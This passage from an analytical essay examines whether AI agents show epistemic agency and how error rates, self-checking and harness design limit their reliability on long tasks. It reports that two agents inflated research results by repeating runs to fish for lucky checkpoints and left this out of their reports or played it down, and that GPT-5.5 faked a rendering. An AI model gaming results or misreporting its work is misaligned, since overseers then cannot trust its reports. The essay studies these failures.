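| A model only continues text | Whether internal states carry information about the world and guide outputs | Whether a system built this way can know anything |
| It has no beliefs | Whether those states are stable, consistent and used | Whether truth is the standard they have to meet |
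| It cannot own commitments | Whether it gives reasons, withdraws refuted claims and keeps promises | Whether anyone should hold it responsible |
| It lacks reflection and resistance | Whether it acts on its doubts and withstands pressure without evidence | Whether agency requires reflection |

Better experiments could change where some of these boundaries lie. If researchers found a consistent internal marker of truth that guided a model's answers on every subject, it would be much harder to claim that the model had no beliefs. But someone who thinks belief requires a body, or membership in a community that can demand reasons, could accept the finding and still deny that the model has beliefs.

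### Two agents that ask the same question

Suppose two agents send a bakery's driver the same message asking when he has to be back. He tells both 10:00, and both plans work. One agent asked because its harness instructed it to send exactly that question. The other, without such an instruction, asks when his return deadline is missing from the records and stops asking once someone adds it, but it can't explain to the manager why it asked.

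The instructed agent is a little like Ham. The agent asked the right question, but not because of anything in its evidence about the driver. An employee who asks a question because her boss told her to is still acting, but the boss deserves the credit for noticing that the information was missing. The agent may still show epistemic agency in what it does next, for instance if it works out that a 10:00 return rules out one of the routes.

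The uninstructed agent is more like Tia. Its question depends on what the records contain, the kind of dependence Kearl and Simion look for. Its inability to explain itself counts against it only on some views. Kornblith would presumably think this matters little, since an explanation would come from a further process that might be unreliable. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that the reasoning a model writes down can have little to do with whether its final answer is correct, so even a fluent explanation might not show why the agent asked.

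Hieronymi's account makes the case harder to decide. People often believe things without being able to say exactly why. But she holds that someone who didn't understand that people can be asked why they believe something wouldn't understand what it is to believe. The manager could test this by telling the agent that all drivers are now free until noon. If the agent dropped its question and revised its plan, it would at least be treating the limit as something evidence can overturn.

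The table shows what each position implies about the two agents. The last column is partly inference, because not all of these works discuss who should answer for an AI agent's mistakes.

| Position | Instructed agent | Uninstructed agent | Who answers for a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epistemological Fault Lines* | Completes a pattern | Completes a pattern | People |
| Leighton | Follows norms without owning them | Follows norms without owning them | People |
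| *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* | Lacks reflective control | Lacks reflective control | People, who keep authority over what counts as knowledge |
| Kearl, Simion | Shows little agency in asking | Shows agency in asking | Possibly the agent, to the degree that it can respond to evidence |
| Marchal and colleagues | May qualify together with its harness | Qualifies if it pursues knowledge without sustained human input | Left to governance |

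These positions differ little in what they imply about behaviour. All of them are consistent with the instructed agent continuing to ask after the limit appeared in the records, and the uninstructed one stopping. Even describing a model as a random walk is consistent with this, because the probabilities depend on the context. The manager could also choose between the agents without settling the philosophical question. A fixed instruction works well if the same fact is missing every morning, while an agent that notices gaps for itself is more useful if the missing facts vary.

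The disagreement is largest when something goes wrong. An experienced human dispatcher might also ask the driver on a hunch she couldn't explain. If she failed to ask one morning and the driver was late, the manager could reprimand her, and she could apologise and resolve to ask next time. Leighton would say that the agent can't accept blame as she does, however similar its messages are. On Simion's criterion, the agent might at least have used its epistemic agency badly, as George did.

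In practice, some person will have to answer for the plan in either case, but that person is easier to find for the instructed agent. If it fails to ask, the manager can look for the missing instruction and whoever should have written it. Nobody decided that the other agent should ask about the driver's return, so when it fails to ask, responsibility falls on whoever chose to send out its plans without checking them.

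## How weak epistemic agency limits the reliability of agents

Anyone who sends out an agent's plans without checking them needs to know how often those plans will be wrong. That depends on how well the agent does each step and on whether it notices problems. A long task has many points where a fact can be missing or a mistake can be made, and an agent that doesn't notice will build its later steps on the mistake. If the bakery's agent wrongly assumes at the start that both drivers are free until noon, it can do everything else perfectly and still make one driver late.

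### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability *e*. It catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, and a single surviving error spoils the result. If the steps are independent of one another, then

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

The table shows the result for an agent that gets 98% of its steps right.

| Errors caught and repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps |
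|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| 30% | 75% | 24% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |

The middle row roughly matches the results for Luo and colleagues' terminal agents. Multiplying the agents' detection and repair rates gives 30%, although those rates describe whole solutions rather than single steps.

In the formula, avoiding an error and repairing it have the same effect. Halving the error rate to 1% would raise success over 20 steps from 67% to 82%, and so would catching and repairing half of the errors. We therefore can't tell from a rising success rate alone whether agents are making fewer mistakes or catching more of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on evaluations by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

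Agents can also introduce errors when they try to correct themselves. An agent that makes errors in 2% of its steps and corrects 90% of them will complete a task requiring 20 correct steps about 96% of the time. If it also spoils 1% of its correct steps by "fixing" them, its success rate falls to 79%.

A missing fact can do more harm than one would expect from the average error rate. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps never fail, but the other fails 40% of the time because it depends on when the driver will return and the agent doesn't ask. The average step succeeds 98% of the time, but the task succeeds only 60% of the time, and more skill at the other 19 steps wouldn't raise that rate.

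### When errors have a common cause

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but errors in one run often share a cause. If an agent misreads 2% of requests, gets every step wrong when it does, and makes no other mistakes, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and so does the whole task. If errors instead never occur together, each of the 20 steps fails in a different 2% of runs, and the task succeeds 60% of the time. Without repairs, a 98% success rate per step is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 60% to 98%. Independent errors give 67%, near the bottom of this range, so multiplying success rates will often underestimate how often long tasks succeed.

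However, errors with a common cause are harder to repair. Suppose a third of an agent's errors are misunderstandings and the rest are slips, and its checks catch 90% of slips but no misunderstandings. One round of checks then catches 60% of all errors, and a second round that catches 90% of the remaining slips raises the total to only 66%. If each round instead had an independent 60% chance of catching any error, two rounds would catch 84%. Over 20 steps, the agent would succeed 87% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second.

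Tasks also vary in how many mistakes an agent can make and still succeed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long stretches of play without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest, probably in part because the easier game leaves more room to recover from a poor choice. The number of decisions in a task therefore predicts an agent's chances poorly unless one also knows how much a bad decision lowers them.

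### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 67% of the time can look excellent or terrible, depending on how one counts repeated attempts. If *p* is its chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, then

- the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*.

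With five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is over 99%, but the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 13%. A bakery that needs a plan that works every morning should care about pass^k.

How fast pass^k falls also reveals something about the failures. If an agent always solved two thirds of its tasks and never solved the rest, its average pass^k would stay at 67% however many attempts one counted, and the manager could learn which tasks to give it. Ríos-García and colleagues found nothing so convenient. When agents had to identify molecules from spectra or ions in a solution, pass^k dropped below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent with an even chance on every attempt would show about the same decline. There were evidently few tasks of these kinds that the agents solved dependably, and replaying the opening steps of a successful run did little to slow the decline.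 (These rates come from models that were already old by late 2026.)

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. When Luo and colleagues' terminal agents checked their solutions, only about half of those that passed were correct. If such an agent starts afresh until an attempt passes, it will submit a correct solution about half of the time, however many attempts it is allowed, because wrong solutions keep passing too. If its check passed every correct solution and no wrong ones, everything it submitted would be correct, and with the agents' average of 32% correct first solutions, ten attempts would produce a correct solution 98% of the time.

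### Where the checker is exact

Mathematics has a check of this kind. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and its checker rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. This means no circuit of reasonable size can compute the permanent of a matrix, although small circuits can compute the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proofs came with Lean versions, which certify them to a higher standard than journals normally require.

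Another proof shows how much an exact checker can contribute. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. If each line were an independent step and an agent averaged one error per million lines, it would write a proof of that length without an error about once in 36 million attempts. An agent could hardly produce such a proof through care alone, but if a checker shows it exactly which lines fail, it can keep repairing them until none do.

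These proofs refute the strong claim that agents with unreliable judgement can't complete very long tasks correctly. They are weaker evidence that the agents' judgement is good, because Lean checked the work for them. The proofs may still reflect a good deal of another kind of epistemic agency, since something in the system other than Lean had to choose each lemma and decide when an approach was hopeless. We can't tell from the finished proofs whether the system found them through discerning inquiry or through an enormous number of attempts.

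Lean verifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so people have to make sure that the statement expresses what they want to know. In the late 1970s, mathematicians settled what to prove for VP ≠ VNP.

When no exact checker is available, people can check the work themselves, with much more effort. Aaronson describes a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for the classic problem of finding a network's minimum spanning tree, which runs in time proportional to the size of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and the three researchers verified them before simplifying the presentation. Such checking may be slow. Of the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, only some had Lean certificates, and according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), people had so far understood almost none of the proofs.

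### Where people have to judge the result

Most office work has no automatic checker like the proof assistant Lean. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

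A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can easily average 82% without producing any acceptable work. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each of them 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

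Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Relying on first attempts would lower the repair rate *r* in the formula, because it gives an agent little chance to find errors. Preferring its own output would also lower *r*, because the agent can learn little from comparing that output with better work.

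An agent's false assumption can pass into its conclusions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It could easily have tested this explanation by repeating some of the failed runs with a higher limit, since getting answers would have pointed to the setup as the cause.

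Other failures at Epoch had little to do with epistemic agency. When asked for a graphic in the organisation's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, which looks more like weak design than a failure to inquire. The scores don't separate these two kinds of failure, so we can't tell from them how much of the shortfall came from gaps and errors that the models failed to notice. Eleven tasks from one organisation are also a small sample.

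Noticing a problem doesn't help if the agent carries on regardless. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains that came from repeating runs.

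Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. This works even for a useless method, because scores vary randomly between runs. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The records show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

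Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, being better at noticing problems would not have been enough to fix it, because the agents had already identified the flaw. The researchers still had to check every result themselves.

These figures are changing quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The Decoder reported that agents could complete 16% of the projects in a test of freelance work at professional quality, up from 2.5% eight months earlier.

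### What would show that an unasked question caused a failure

All of these cases come from tests. When an agent fails in ordinary use, it is harder to tell whether weak epistemic agency was the cause. If the bakery's driver comes back late and complains, the agent may have failed to ask about his limit, or there may have been an accident on the ring road.

To attribute a failure to weak epistemic agency, an investigator would need to establish from the agent's log and the people involved that the agent lacked a fact or held a false assumption, that it could have found this out, and that doing so would probably have changed the result. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment seems to meet all three conditions, because the missing answers were in its own results and it could have raised the limit. A late delivery would not meet them if the driver had been unreachable all night.

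Even then, the user or the harness may be partly responsible. If the manager had told the agent never to message drivers, the agent would have been following instructions by not asking. A count of deployment failures would also miss cases where the same false assumption happened to do no harm, such as on a quiet morning. For both reasons, incident reports can show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

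### Improving the model or the harness

Developers who want an agent to overlook less can change the model or the harness around it. The evidence seems contradictory about which matters more. In Ríos-García and colleagues' analysis, the harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in scientific success. But in AM-BENCH, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for missing information far more often in one harness than in another. Cao and colleagues' harness also got more correct answers from a model by using the model's own confidence ratings.

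*Finding the Right Fit*, by Li and colleagues, helps to reconcile these results. It tested five models, each in the same four harnesses, on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
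| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

In an analysis of variance on this table, differences between the models' averages account for 88% of the variation, differences between the harnesses' averages for only 2%, and particular pairings of model and harness for the remaining 10%. The harnesses' share is small because a harness that suits one model can hinder another. GPT-6 Astra got its best score with PI and Claude Opus 5 got its worst, and these effects cancel out in PI's average.

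The shares also depend on which models one includes. In the full table, the best model solved about half of the tasks and the worst fewer than a tenth, so the models are bound to account for most of the variation. With only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the models' averages account for about 42% of the variation, the harnesses' averages for 13%, and specific pairings of model and harness for 46%. Some of this is chance, since each pairing has only one scored run per task. Still, a low average effect of harnesses, such as the 1.5%, doesn't show that the choice of harness is unimportant for a given model.

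Li and colleagues also studied how agents recovered from failures, examining 192 signs of failure, such as error messages, in ten pairs of runs, each pair with the same model and task but different harnesses. In 180 cases, the model responded without prompting from the harness. Models most often diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, which resolved 116 of the 133 problems on which they tried it.

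The models were therefore fairly good at repairing a failure once they received a sign of it. Whether they received one, and had time to use it, depended on the harness:

- PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs in PI got stuck on a final command that never finished. Those agents received no error message to respond to.
- OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. This ended 55 runs, in 48 of which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required part missing.
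- openJiuwen lets the model continue when it reaches the limit on the length of a response. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn at least some credit.

A capable model can make up for some of these gaps by arranging to find out whether something has gone wrong. In PI, to take a small example, GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands, so a stuck command would produce a sign of failure.

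Training can also fit a model to its harness. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a method that trains models by reinforcement learning inside existing harnesses. The same model's improvement ranged from 0.6 points in its own harness, Qwen Code, to 22.6 points in Codex. A developer who tested only one of these harnesses would get a very different impression of how much the training could achieve, depending on which one they used.

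Newer models also seem to learn more from their own experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. If the test gave earlier models the same opportunities, most of this gain must come from the models themselves. But a board game gives clear results after every playthrough, so the result is little evidence of whether models notice facts that nobody has mentioned.

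### Gaps that nobody foresaw

The failures that Li and colleagues analyzed came with signs, such as an error message from a program, but a missing fact usually doesn't produce any sign. A harness can handle a missing fact with a fixed rule, such as the one to message both drivers, but only if its designer anticipated that the fact might be missing.

Let *f* be the share of errors and gaps that the designer foresaw, and suppose the harness catches all of these. If the model catches a share *m* of the others, the total share caught is

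*r* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*

Suppose the designer foresaw 70% of the errors. In the task with 20 steps and 2% errors, the harness would raise the success rate from 67% to 89% if the model caught nothing else. The rate would be 92% if the model caught 30% of the remaining errors, and nearly 99% if it caught 90% of them. A good harness helps a great deal here, but the last ten percentage points depend on what the model notices itself.

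Designers also learn from failures. Each time someone traces a late delivery to a missing fact, the designer can add a rule, so *f* should rise. In a bakery that sends out the same two vans every morning, the rules might cover nearly everything within a year. Research is less repetitive. After GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, a designer could add a rule to rerun any experiment in which many runs return nothing, but the next project may go wrong in a way that no rule covers. Each rule also adds work, because the agent has to follow it even when no fact is missing.

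A more general instruction in the harness, such as to list assumptions before acting or to consider what the request leaves out, can cover more cases. Matsnev found that prompting agents to look for gaps made them better at catching incomplete requests. But the instruction only prompts the model to look. The model still has to think of the driver's return time, which appears nowhere in the records.

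Adding a second model as a critic has a similar limit. According to The Decoder, a second agent in the freelance test reviewed each result like a demanding client, and the first agent then revised its work. The article also describes how GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, an image supposedly produced from a 3D model. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry. An AI judge can miss such a trick for the same reasons as the agent it is judging.

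Marchal and colleagues want agents to be competent, show intellectual virtues, and make claims that others can test. They also want technical systems outside the agent to record where information came from. Such records let a person notice a gap that both the model and the harness's designer missed. If the bakery's plan listed each driver's return time and the source of each limit, the manager could see within seconds that one driver was due back at 10:15 and that nobody had confirmed he was free.
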